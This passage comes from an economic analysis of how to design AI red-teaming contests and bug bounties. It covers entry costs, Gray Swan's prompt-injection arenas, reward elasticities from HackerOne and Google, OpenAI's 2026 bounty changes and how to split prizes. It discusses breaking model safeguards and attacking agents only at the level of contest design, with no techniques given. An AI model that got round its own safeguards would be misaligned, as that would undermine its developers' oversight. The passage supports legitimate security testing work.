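An older line of work recommends keeping most people out. Gersbach and colleagues describe their model as the entry stage of the research tournament in Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995). Taylor's contestants pay to enter, then decide in each period whether to pay for another attempt at an invention, and the best invention at the deadline wins. Taylor concluded that free entry is usually a mistake because contestants with many rivals do too little research, and that the sponsor does better to limit the number of contestants and charge an entry fee.

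Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, argued that for a large class of contests the best number of contestants is two. The Tullock formula from the previous section can show why. Suppose the sponsor wants $5,000 of total effort and each entrant has a fixed entry cost of $500.

- With two entrants, a $10,000 prize is needed. Each expects a profit of $2,500 before the entry cost, so the sponsor can charge each of them $2,000 for a place. The net cost is $6,000.
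- With ten entrants, a prize of $5,556 is enough. But each expects a profit of only $56, so the sponsor has to pay each of them $444 to take part. The net cost is $10,000.

In both cases the sponsor pays for the effort plus everyone's entry costs, so the cheapest field is the smallest one in which people still compete, which is two contestants. When contestants differ in ability, the sponsor also has to find the best two. Fullerton and McAfee proposed auctioning the places and making all bidders pay what they bid, even if they lose. Ordinary auctions may choose the wrong people, because the value of a place depends on who gets the other one.

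These arguments apply poorly to red-teaming when the sponsor wants coverage or has a hard target, because the Tullock formula counts only total effort. If each of two finalists has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, both will miss it 81% of the time.

An auction also depends on people knowing how good they are. According to Kahn, the best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Someone like that would probably not have bid for one of two places in 2024, and few sponsors would have thought to offer one. This objection is weaker now that regular entrants have track records.

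Fees are also a difficulty because Taylor's model suits firms with research budgets, while many red-teamers are hobbyists. Stormrae charged participants by selling credits, and put 70% of the revenue into the prize pool. Its participants sent about four prompts each, compared with more than 200 in the free HackAPrompt 1.0. The two contests differed in many other ways, so the fee may not explain the whole gap. But unlike a one-off entry fee, a charge that rises with use discourages the effort the sponsor wants.

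The case for a small field is stronger when each participant is expensive to admit. A sponsor testing an unreleased model may have to vet each person, have them sign a nondisclosure agreement and give them secure access. The sponsor then has good reason to admit few people and choose them carefully, though past results are probably a better guide than bids. The qualifier held with NIST worked roughly this way, narrowing 457 people to a pool of 30.

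### What it costs to enter an AI contest

Learning the environment is often what takes entrants the most effort. Early contests asked people to type into a chat window, which anyone could do at once. An attack on an AI agent may involve a web page, a code repository or a computer network, and the entrant has to understand how the agent uses it. In Gray Swan's six-week contest on coding agents in late 2025, conventional hacking skills mattered as much as AI skills, according to its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025). Entering took little effort for people who already had those skills, but it would presumably have taken the Melbourne lawyer much more.

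Access to the models is usually free because the platform hosts them and the sponsors pay, though Stormrae is an exception. Even on a free platform, people may spend their own money on AI tools or on practice elsewhere. A refundable deposit meant to deter spam is also an entry cost, since some people can't spare the money or don't trust the judges to return it.

Some people can't enter, however large the prize. As of 2025, Gray Swan required entrants to be 18 or over and barred participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also had an age limit and was void in certain places. Sponsors may have little choice about these restrictions, but they reduce coverage. A contest closed to people in Iran loses many of those best placed to test a model in Persian, and Singapore's result in Khmer shows how much testing in another language can reveal.

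High standards for payment also discourage entry. In one contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. This sensibly excludes lucky results, but someone whose attack works in four cases out of five has done most of the work and isn't paid. Minimum payouts, where a platform holds small winnings until they reach a set amount, would have a similar effect on people who expect to win only a little.

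For professionals, the main cost of entering is probably the paid work they turn down. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft reports that Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest paid $171,000 and drew nearly 2,000 people, an average of less than $90 each, though the best entrants earned far more. Professionals can instead work by the hour and get paid even if they find nothing. Reflection AI, for example, bought 1,500 hours of red-teaming from two staffing companies while developing its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

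### Gray Swan's October 2026 contest

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its Arena with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November. Reflection describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and coordinates its tools in real products.

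The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models, which he attributed to the technical skill the work now requires. In the first contest, the easiest models broke within minutes, and clever attackers could usually break even the best defended within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more expertise than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's chat channel on Discord still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep them interested.

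Published entry figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Gray Swan gives figures for autumn 2024, and Croft gives them for spring 2025. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) gives them for an indirect prompt injection contest whose results came out in March 2026.

| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Attempts per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | about 160 |
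| Spring 2025 | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 464 | 272,000 | about 590 |

The number of entrants fell by about three quarters between the second contest and the third. But the contests had different tasks and rules, and any difference in prizes or publicity would also affect entry. Entrants to the third contest still averaged hundreds of attempts each, so those who entered don't seem to have lost interest.

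The table also shows that the size of a community is a poor guide to the size of a contest. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people, and the 464 entrants would be about 2% of that.

Fredrikson's company sells access to skilled red-teamers, so he has a commercial reason to say they are scarce. But his explanation is plausible and fits the search model. More robust AI models lower the chance of success, and more complicated targets raise the entry cost. The new prize pool is about 75% larger than the spring 2025 total. In the search model, either a 75% rise in the lowest entry cost or a 43% fall in the chance of finding a flaw would offset that increase.

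It is unclear whether the shortage is mainly of able people or of willing ones. Training could fix a shortage of skills, but people who already have the skills and stay away need more money or a contest that is easier to enter. The number of entrants in October's contest, and how many of them were new, would be useful evidence, but Gray Swan and its sponsors do not seem to have published either figure, or a count of breaks, by early December. The Beam report, published in November, mentions the contest but gives no results.

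### Lowering the cost for the right people

A large open contest attracts the people who give up the least to enter, and they are not always the most skilled. A student with free evenings may enter while a security consultant stays away. In an extension of the search model, Gersbach and colleagues show that people with a better chance of finding the flaw are willing to give up more to enter, which offsets the problem a little. But an expert whose time is worth five times as much needs roughly five times the chance of winning. Subsidies help most when they go to capable people who would almost find it worthwhile to enter without them.

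**Practice rounds** are cheap and reach beginners. Gray Swan started the Proving Ground, a series of weekly challenges, in June 2025. It released four new tasks every Wednesday, left old ones open to latecomers, and gave points and a public record of results instead of large prizes. The relaunched Arena adds beginner challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could become fairly competent without years of experience.

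People also learn from practice how good they are. The search model assumes that everyone knows their chance of finding the flaw, but a newcomer can only guess. A few free rounds might persuade a talented lawyer to enter and an overconfident programmer to stop. The most useful figure is how many people who start in practice rounds later score a break in a contest with prizes, which Gray Swan's Discord membership doesn't measure.

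Better information reduces the effort every entrant must put into learning. In the contest with the 7% success rate, Gray Swan let entrants see the models' hidden instructions and reasoning, as well as the judges' criteria, so they spent less time guessing. But real attackers may not have the same information, so the results could overstate how easily they would succeed.

Credits for using models help only if access is a real expense, so they would change little on a platform that already hosts the models for free. HackAPrompt 1.0 gave credits to its winners, which may have made the prizes more attractive but did not reduce the cost of trying. Credits given at the start would reduce that cost, and they are worth less than cash to someone who does not intend to test anything.

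Newcomer prizes give beginners a realistic target. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* reports that in spring 2025 the company offered $100 to each of the first 50 new users to score a break. The offer cost at most $5,000, and the company paid only for successful breaks. For a hobbyist, $100 may justify a few evenings of learning, but it would hardly tempt a consultant. Limiting the offer to the first 50 also favoured people who were free when the contest opened. A prize for any newcomer's first break during the contest would avoid this, but its total cost would be harder to predict.

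The *Artificial Bugs* paper proposes that sponsors create another kind of easy win by planting a flaw in the system and paying people who find it. This makes searching worthwhile even for those who doubt they will find a real flaw. In the $10,000 example, moving the whole prize to a planted flaw that every searcher finds would raise the ceiling for the real flaw from 80% to 86%. That result depends on the assumption that anyone looking for the planted flaw is also looking for the real one. In a red-teaming contest, people could find the planted flaw, collect the prize and leave, so a sponsor who tries this should probably put only a small part of the budget into it.

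**Travel grants** matter only for in-person events, where people must pay for a trip before they can win anything. To someone with a 10% chance of winning, a $1,000 grant is worth as much as an extra $10,000 on the prize, but the sponsor has to pay a grant to every traveller. If ten equally good people would come anyway, ten grants cost the same as adding $10,000 to the prize and give each person the same expected benefit. Grants are better value when they go to people who would otherwise stay at home or who dislike risk. Offering them to those who do well in an online qualifier is a reasonable way to find capable people, and asking who needs the money would narrow the list further.

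**Invitations** avoid much of the uncertainty about who will turn up. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants test models that sometimes have no safeguards. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft finds outside testers through its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Such partnerships can bring in people with rare knowledge who would never compete for a prize.

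There is no general theoretical answer to whether organizers should invite people based on their past results. In the search model, a selective contest can raise or lower the chance of finding a flaw, because it excludes some searchers but gives the rest more reason to take part. Past results can also be a poor guide to current ability, since someone who excelled against chatbots in 2024 may struggle with agents now.

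Adding invited experts to an open crowd can also lower the chance of finding a flaw if they all compete for the same prize. In the example where costs cluster below the prize, adding an expert who always searches but has only an 11% chance of success makes the two original people less willing to search. The overall chance of success falls from 31% to 29%. An expert who was certain to find the flaw would be worth adding, but a sponsor who can't be sure of that may be safer giving the experts a separate target or budget.

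Open contests also supply the people sponsors later invite. In spring 2025, the ten entrants with the most breaks qualified for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. By June, Gray Swan (2025) had hired more than ten of its entrants as contractors. The prospect of a job makes a contest more attractive, particularly to people early in their careers, without adding to the prize money. Hiring entrants may also shrink the open pool over time, because people with a steady income from private testing give up more by spending three weeks on a public contest.

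## How much additional effort larger prizes buy

A larger prize may bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away, lead existing participants to work harder, and draw people from rival contests. The sponsor gains in every case, but people who only switch contests add nothing to the total amount of testing. If four AI developers all double their prizes to attract the same few experts, they may mostly pay more for work they were already getting.

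Few studies separate these effects. Most report the supply elasticity, the percentage change in valid reports when the reward rises by 1%, which combines all three. The elasticity also determines what an additional report costs. Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 each for 100 reports and the elasticity is 0.2. Getting one more report takes a 5% higher reward. The sponsor then pays $50 more on each of the 100 reports it would have received anyway, or $5,000, plus about $1,000 for the new one. With a reward R and an elasticity E,

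cost of one more report = R × (1 + 1/E).

If the elasticity were 1, the additional report would cost only $2,000. The formula applies to bounties and to payment per break, where every successful entrant gets the higher rate.

### Choosing between contests

*Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models people choosing among several contests with different rewards. Each contest is an all-pay auction, meaning that everyone who enters does the work but only the best entry wins. The main finding, as summarised in *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021), is that participation rises only with the logarithm of the reward. Raising the reward from $10,000 to $100,000 therefore attracts only as many additional people as raising it from $1,000 to $10,000.

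A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose an entrant wins only if nobody better enters the same contest, and the number of better entrants varies randomly around an average of m. The chance that none turns up is exp(−m). Leaving aside the cost of effort, a contest that pays R and one that pays 2R are equally attractive when

R × exp(−m) = 2R × exp(−m′), so m′ = m + ln 2 ≈ m + 0.69.

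On average, less than one additional stronger rival is enough to cancel out a doubled prize.

The same reasoning explains why skilled people gather in the richer contests. Someone near the top expects few stronger rivals anywhere, so the largest prize is nearly always the best choice. Weaker entrants would face many stronger rivals there, so many of them do better to enter a contest with a smaller prize. A large prize may therefore change who enters more than how many do. But the model can't show whether a larger prize would bring new people into the field, because it assumes a fixed population in which each person picks one contest, so every additional entrant comes from another contest.

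The best experimental test took place on Taskcn, a large Chinese site where people compete to complete posted tasks. In *Crowdsourcing with All-pay Auctions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2012) posted tasks with higher and lower rewards, and arranged for some tasks to receive a high-quality entry early. Higher rewards brought significantly more submissions and attracted better users. The published version of the paper reports that the submissions were also better.

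Sponsors tend to pay more for harder tasks, which attract fewer successful entries. A simple comparison of ordinary contests can therefore make larger prizes look ineffective. The researchers avoided this problem, the main one in this field, by varying the rewards themselves. However, their experiment can't separate new effort from effort diverted from other tasks on the same site, so the result might have been much weaker if every task had paid more.

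Skilled users were significantly less likely to enter a task that already had a good solution, and later submissions were worse overall. Liu and colleagues noted that theory had not predicted this. A sponsor who raises the prize and then displays a strong early leader could deter some of the people the money was meant to attract. This risk is greatest when only one entrant can win, as in an all-pay auction. If the sponsor pays for each break instead, entrants can still earn plenty after someone else succeeds early.

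### What HackerOne's records show

Bug bounties have produced far more data than AI contests. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed the August 2014 to January 2020 records of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Using more than 3,800 observations, each covering one programme in one month, they estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme.

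In the main regressions, doubling the bounty was associated with roughly half an additional valid report per month, while the median programme received four per month. The regressions adjusted for the programme's age, how quickly the company resolved reports, and how many other programmes were starting. Some versions also adjusted for the company's industry, revenue and public profile, and another compared each programme with itself over time.

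The estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no measure of bug severity. Once a programme's easy bugs are gone, it receives fewer reports, but they are more serious and better paid, so in the data its high bounty seems to have failed to attract people. The researchers used statistical techniques to address similar problems in two other variables, but not in the bounty. They also could not measure how much software each programme opened to testing. Ng worked for HackerOne, which had a commercial interest in showing that companies with small budgets could benefit from bounties.

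The bounties were also small, with a median of about $367, so the study is weak evidence of how people respond to $100,000. HackerOne's programme managers told the researchers that newcomers cared least about bounty size and that the best hackers, who had other opportunities, cared more. An average over all reports could easily hide that difference.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied researchers' payoffs in 35 public programmes on the same platform. For each programme, they estimated how often a researcher reached a first, second or tenth bug, and how much that researcher had earned by then. Rewards rose with each bug, but the chance of getting that far fell faster. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that shrinks as k^(−0.45), where k is the number of the bug, so the payoff at the tenth bug is about 35% of that at the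 first. Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff grows slowly, as k^0.19, so a researcher does better to switch between programmes than to keep searching in one.

People may stop after two bugs because they have run out of ideas, or because they are bored or busy. The records don't show which, and Maillart and colleagues had no data on the time people spent. Still, the pattern suggests that larger rewards can get only so much from any one person. Doubling the reward won't give a new idea to someone who has already tried everything they know, but recruiting another person might produce one. In these data, a programme with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many bugs, although programmes with more bugs to find would also attract more people.

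New programmes seemed to draw people away from old ones. In the simplest regression, each launch in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Bug discoveries also fell after a programme opened, in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. A typical programme would have about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first.

Studies disagree on whether new programmes reduce reports to existing ones. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect, and suggested that HackerOne had recruited enough people to keep up with demand. Their data included private programmes, whose invited researchers may be less likely to leave. But Sridhar's thesis, *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes did reduce reports. The finding evidently depends on the sample and the method, and the effect may have changed as the platform grew.

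### Google's 2024 increase

Rewards in Google's main bounty programme had hardly changed since 2013 when Google raised them in July 2024. The maximum for the most sensitive targets, called Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important targets stayed much the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), whose authors were all at Google, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

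| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 → 3.3 | up about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

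Google's reviewers labeled reports of exceptional quality "high merit." The overall elasticity is close to the HackerOne estimate, but the elasticity for high-merit reports is much higher than for the rest.

The Tier 0 figure needs the most caution. The paper's numbers imply about six such bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. With so few bugs, a handful of productive people could account for most of the change. The method also exaggerates large changes, since it counts a tenfold rise as 900%. Using logarithms, as economists often do for big changes, gives an elasticity of about 3 for Tier 0 and 0.3 overall. Google also redrew the target categories in its new reward table, so some of the increase may come from how staff labelled the bugs.

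Two smaller Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change provide a rough comparison. They received 11% more bugs per month after July 2024, an increase small enough to be chance, and the number of high-value bugs did not rise significantly. This makes it less likely that a general trend explains the results. But the average payment in those programmes rose by 76%, presumably because the mix of bugs changed. The average payment is therefore an imperfect measure of the reward on offer, and the elasticities depend on that measure.

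The increase in the total count is also less certain than it looks. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme and some publicity in October 2024, but the increase in high-value bugs remained.

Google spent about $148,000 more per month and received 13 more bugs. If the higher rewards caused the whole change, each additional bug cost roughly $11,500, and each additional high-merit report cost about $16,800. Both figures are well above the new average payments because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported at the old rates. Whether the increase was worthwhile depends on what the best bugs would have cost if an attacker had found them.

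Wang and colleagues also examined who did the additional work. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers, and none of the most productive had moved from Google's other programmes. People who had taken part before the increase also found more of the high-value bugs. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29% to 14%. Veterans seem to have turned to better-paid targets, while the larger rewards attracted a few skilled newcomers.

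Those newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. As far as the researchers knew, no major competitor raised its rewards during the period, so Google's became relatively more generous. An industry-wide increase would probably have brought Google fewer newcomers. High-value reports also seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier bugs. The six-month result may therefore overstate what a permanent increase would bring.

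This is a reason for a red-teaming sponsor to raise the reward for rare and difficult breaks rather than raise every reward equally. However, evidence from software bugs applies only partly to red-teaming, because a researcher who knows Google's systems can choose to look for a more serious bug, but nobody knows how many people could find a universal jailbreak if the prize were large enough.

### Medals, reputation and enjoyment

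Older innovation prizes provide some evidence that recognition can matter more than cash. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries and were associated with better patents in the same fields, and medals had more effect than money. The link with patents was especially clear when the society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, which makes it less likely that the society was simply offering prizes in fields that inventors were already entering.

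*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) examines the awards at the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London. US patenting then rose about 40% more in the prize-winning technologies than in others on display. Moser and Nicholas point to publicity as an important reason. The judges may also have picked technologies in which patenting was about to rise anyway. The researchers adjusted for earlier patenting trends, but a good judge may notice promise before it appears in patent records.

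A medal could help a Victorian manufacturer sell more machines. A good result can similarly lead to a job or consulting work for a red-teamer, as it did for some of Gray Swan's entrants. But the red-teamer has to be allowed to tell people about the result, which many contests restrict.

Many bug hunters, too, are motivated by more than money. According to Sridhar and Ng, the vast majority on HackerOne worked part time, and 27% were full-time students. People also hoped to gain experience, earn standing among other hackers, or impress an employer. A student who wants to learn may care little whether a bug pays $400 or $600.

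However, a 2023 survey of bug hunters by Akgul and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that rewards were among the most important motives. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* reports that a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 people found bounties were becoming a significant source of income for many of them. Such surveys reach people who already take part, so they miss anyone who looked at the rewards and decided against it. A sponsor also needs to know what another $10,000 would change, and general questions about motives don't show this, because someone who hunts bugs for fun may still pick the target that pays best.

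Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Incidental researchers find a bug while using a product or pursuing a hobby, and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. Professionals depend on the income and choose targets with pay in mind. This would explain why Google's increase brought in better newcomers but not more of them. The paper had no direct information about people's jobs or motives, so this is an untested interpretation of the pattern.

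People also need to believe that more work will improve their chances. An experiment by Ho and colleagues, again cited by Wang and colleagues, found that larger bonuses improved online work when people thought effort would affect the result. A larger prize may therefore draw little extra effort to a target that entrants believe they can't break.

### What experts could earn elsewhere

The strongest reason to expect experts to respond to large rewards is that they have other ways to earn. Consider a consultant who earns $150 an hour and thinks that 40 hours on a target would give a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw. The work costs $6,000 in lost income, so the reward has to exceed $120,000 for the work to be worthwhile. Raising it from $20,000 to $100,000 has no effect on this consultant, but raising it to $125,000 does. A sponsor could conclude from the first increase that experts don't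 care about money, when the reward was still too small to attract them.

Such a threshold could also explain why studies of small bounties find so little response. A bounty of $367 is too small to motivate most experts, and so is one of $734.

Security experts have long been able to earn money from consulting, company jobs and paid testing, as Dark Reading notes, though these often require business skills, formal qualifications or living in the right place. AI developers now buy such work too, as Reflection AI did for its Beam model. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would test its defences alongside its staff. Each new contract may raise the reward needed to attract the remaining experts.

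Hackers may also sell flaws to illicit buyers or to exploit brokers, who resell them. Wang and colleagues say that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower range of bugs. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports per month than companies in most other industries. Some hackers may be selling flaws in banks' systems to criminals, who can easily profit from them. But banks may also have better security and so fewer bugs to report, and Sridhar and Ng's abstract describes the industry differences as statistically uncertain.

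Outbidding such buyers on every flaw would be very expensive for a sponsor. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarises work with economists at MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone does not control this market. It recommends that defenders also pay for tools and techniques that help people find flaws. HackerOne sells bounty services, but this advice does not obviously favour its business. Little is known about what criminals or brokers would pay for a way around an AI model's safeguards. Such a workaround would probably lose value quickly if the developer could patch it within days.

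### The 2026 increases

OpenAI has raised its rewards for security flaws twice in recent years. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that the earlier increase took the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the November 2026 change left the maximum base payment at $100,000, with bonuses bringing the top payout to $172,000. Rewards for medium, high and critical flaws rose more steeply, and the midpoints of their ranges more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000, unless OpenAI judges them exceptional.

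If actual payments also quadruple, an elasticity of 0.2 implies about a third more valid reports. An elasticity of 1.2, roughly the figure for Google's high-merit reports when calculated with logarithms, implies about five times as many. The effect therefore depends heavily on which reports and which people respond. OpenAI does not seem to have published any results by early December, a month after the increase.

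The scheme fits the earlier evidence fairly well. OpenAI pays a higher multiple of the bounty for high-quality reports, the kind that responded most strongly to larger rewards at Google. It also plans short campaigns with their own bonus pools for newly launched features. Maillart and colleagues recommended something similar, because a major update gives researchers new places to look. The five-tier loyalty scheme is harder to justify from their results, since it rewards people for staying with one programme when new people may be more likely to find new flaws. It could still make sense if regular researchers write better reports, or if OpenAI is worried about losing them to contract work.

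OpenAI will also top up some bounties from the 30 days before the announcement. This may persuade people that they won't lose money by reporting a flaw just before the next increase, though it can't add to the work already done.

Even if reports rise, it will be hard to attribute the rise to the money alone. OpenAI changed the base rewards and the bonuses together, and its own engineers now use AI models to find flaws before outsiders do. Outsiders also have better AI tools, which can increase both useful and worthless reports. To judge the effect of the larger rewards, OpenAI would need to publish the number of valid reports by severity before and after the change, with separate figures for newcomers and regulars.

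Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has also attracted attention in 2026 with a $1 million reward pool. A total pool is harder to compare with the evidence than a posted bounty, because entrants care about the payment for each finding. Split evenly, $1 million pays $50,000 per finding if there are 20 findings, but only $1,000 if there are 1,000. Without the number of findings and a comparable period at lower rewards, the size of the pool can't show how much additional effort it produced.

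OpenAI's increase also applies to security flaws, not to most of the model behaviour that red-teaming contests test. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks, including some that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Quinn, a technology reporter, gives its top reward as $7,500. Unless OpenAI has raised that since, its top security reward is now about 23 times as large. The November increase may therefore draw some people who can do both kinds of work away from testing how the models behave.

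## One prize or several

A sponsor that has settled on a budget still has to divide it. In 1902, the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between a first and a second prize. He proposed a ratio of three to one but never said what the prizes were meant to achieve. That omission matters because the split that gets the most work out of a group may not produce the best single result or attract the most people.

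### Why one prize can produce the most effort

Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, took up Galton's question for a sponsor who wants as much total output as possible. In their model, a fixed group of at least three people compete for a fixed sum. Each person knows their own ability but only the distribution of the others' abilities. The highest output wins, so luck plays no part. The contestants are also risk-neutral.

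Producing an amount x costs a person

cost = c × γ(x),

where c is lower for abler people and the function γ is the same for everyone. Costs are linear if each additional unit costs as much as the one before, concave if it costs less, and convex if it costs more.

A larger first prize makes everyone produce more, and the most able people respond most. A larger second prize encourages people of low or middling ability, who are more likely to come second than first. But the most able people produce less, because they now lose less by missing first place. When the cost of effort is linear or concave, the drop in their output outweighs the gain from everyone else, whatever the distribution of ability, so the sponsor should put all the money into one prize.

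Convex costs, where each additional unit of output takes more effort than the last, can reverse this. The most able people produce the most, so their last units take a lot of effort, and the sponsor loses relatively little when they cut back. Less able people produce less and can add more with little effort.

One of the paper's examples has three entrants, with c equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1. If costs rise with the square of output, the best split gives about 63% of the prize money to the winner and 37% to the runner-up.

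| Change after the switch | Linear costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | −11% | +4% |
| Expected output of the best entrant | −27% | −12% |

With quadratic costs, splitting the prize gets slightly more work out of the group but makes the best result noticeably worse. A sponsor looking for a model's single worst flaw cares mostly about the second row.

Chawla and colleagues proved that if quality rises in proportion to effort, a single prize maximizes the quality of the best entry among all splits fixed in advance. TopCoder has used a split of two-thirds for the winner and one-third for the runner-up, which in their model produces a worse top entry than a single prize.

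It is hard to say whether red-teamers' costs are convex or concave. For someone with a day job, the tenth evening of work is probably harder to spare than the first, which makes costs convex. But once an attacker has learned the environment and found a method that works, each further break may take less effort than the last, which makes them concave. The entrant who wrote 63 nearly identical attacks presumably spent much longer on the first than on the last.

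Moldovanu and Sela also illustrate convex costs with a contest run by the economist Avinash Dixit, who used to offer $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. They report that pain rises very steeply with the length of clapping, and recommend several prizes.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

A single prize can be best even when effort costs are convex. *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs* (Zhang, 2024) gives the exact condition for this. When that condition fails, the sponsor may do better with several prizes of descending size.

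The case for a single prize is weaker when contestants are equally able and know it. Moldovanu and Sela cite a finding by Barut and Kovenock that, in this case, if effort costs are linear, dividing the prize money differently doesn't change total effort as long as last place gets nothing. *Choosing your own luck* summarises a related theorem by Fang, Noe and Strack, which says that when contestants are equally able, more unequal prizes raise effort if costs are concave and lower it if costs are convex. With convex costs, the best design gives equal prizes to everyone except the person who comes last. This would be odd for an open contest but could suit a small invited group whose members have similar records.

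Several prizes can also be better than one when results depend heavily on luck. If one lucky discovery can outscore everything else in a contest, first place depends largely on who happens to make it. Extra work may then do more to improve a contestant's chance of coming third or fourth, so some of the prize money is better spent on those places. This may apply to red-teaming contests when a single idea can work against dozens of targets.

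A second prize is meant to encourage weaker contestants, whom a sponsor could instead keep out by charging an entry fee. In Moldovanu and Sela's quadratic example, the best fee with only one prize is zero, and the sponsor still does better with two prizes.

The assumption of a fixed group of entrants fits red-teaming worst, because people who dislike their chances in an open contest can choose not to enter.

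### When people can stay away

Theorists disagree about how to divide the prize money when people can choose whether to enter. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, considered people who decide only whether to enter and always do their best if they enter. Each person knows how good their entry would be, and everyone has the same entry cost. In this model, the best design pays equal prizes to a certain number of top entrants and nothing to the rest.

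Suppose 40 people could enter a contest with a $10,000 budget, and entering costs each of them $500. The weakest entrant loses to every other entrant, so they can win a single prize only if nobody else enters. A single prize therefore attracts about three people on average, while 18 equal prizes of $556 would attract about 14. In general, the best number of prizes is a little below the budget divided by the entry cost, which here is 20.

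The 11 additional people are all weaker than those the single prize attracts. With one prize, at least one person enters about 95% of the time, and the entrants then always include the best of the 40. Equal prizes therefore greatly increase the number of entrants but improve the best entry only slightly.

They also come close to paying people just for entering, since nearly every entrant wins something. In practice, this would attract people who submit anything at all to collect $556. The model rules this out by assuming that every entry costs $500 to produce and has a fixed quality. Ghosh and Kleinberg also assume that sorting through more entries costs the sponsor nothing, but judging reports is expensive.

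When entry costs vary from person to person, the best design depends on details that a sponsor is unlikely to know. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that a single prize is then a reasonably safe choice, because the expected quality of the best entry is always at least a third of what the best design would achieve.

Sarne and Lepioshkin (2017) changed one assumption and reached the opposite conclusion in *Effective Prize Structure for Simple Crowdsourcing Contests with Participation Costs*. In their model, people don't know how good their entry will be when they decide whether to enter. If everyone also has the same prospects and costs, a single prize is best.

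This is because all entrants then have an equal chance of every prize. The sponsor pays out a single prize whenever at least one person enters, but if the budget is split into several prizes, some of the money goes unclaimed when few people enter, so entering is worth less. Weak entrants don't need a second prize to encourage them, because they don't know they are weak.

Whether one prize or several works better therefore depends on how much the least confident potential entrant knows about their own ability. A single prize suits newcomers to red-teaming, who can often only guess how good they are, while several prizes suit regulars on a platform with public rankings, who know quite well whether they have a chance of coming first. As contests become more regular and entrants build up records, the argument for several prizes should get stronger.

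Sarne and Lepioshkin also found that splitting the money can help when entrants differ and everyone knows how. One of their examples has a strong entrant and four weaker ones. If the example is scaled up to a $10,000 budget, entering costs the strong entrant $3,200 and each weaker one $2,000. With a single prize, the strong entrant and one weaker entrant take part. Moving at least 13% of the money to a second prize brings in a second weaker entrant, and moving 45% brings in a third. Beyond 61%, the strong entrant drops out.

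The sponsor in that example does best when the second prize is larger than the first. Entrants in the model can't choose how hard to work, but entrants in a real red-teaming contest would hold back a good attack to come second, so sponsors should not use this design.

### Searching for one flaw

In the search model of Gersbach and colleagues, where people decide only whether to look for a single flaw, one prize gives the highest chance that somebody finds it, and equal prizes for everyone who finds it give the lowest. A person who finds the flaw can always compete for the first prize, but a second prize is awarded only if somebody else finds it too. Moving money from the first prize to the second therefore makes searching less attractive.

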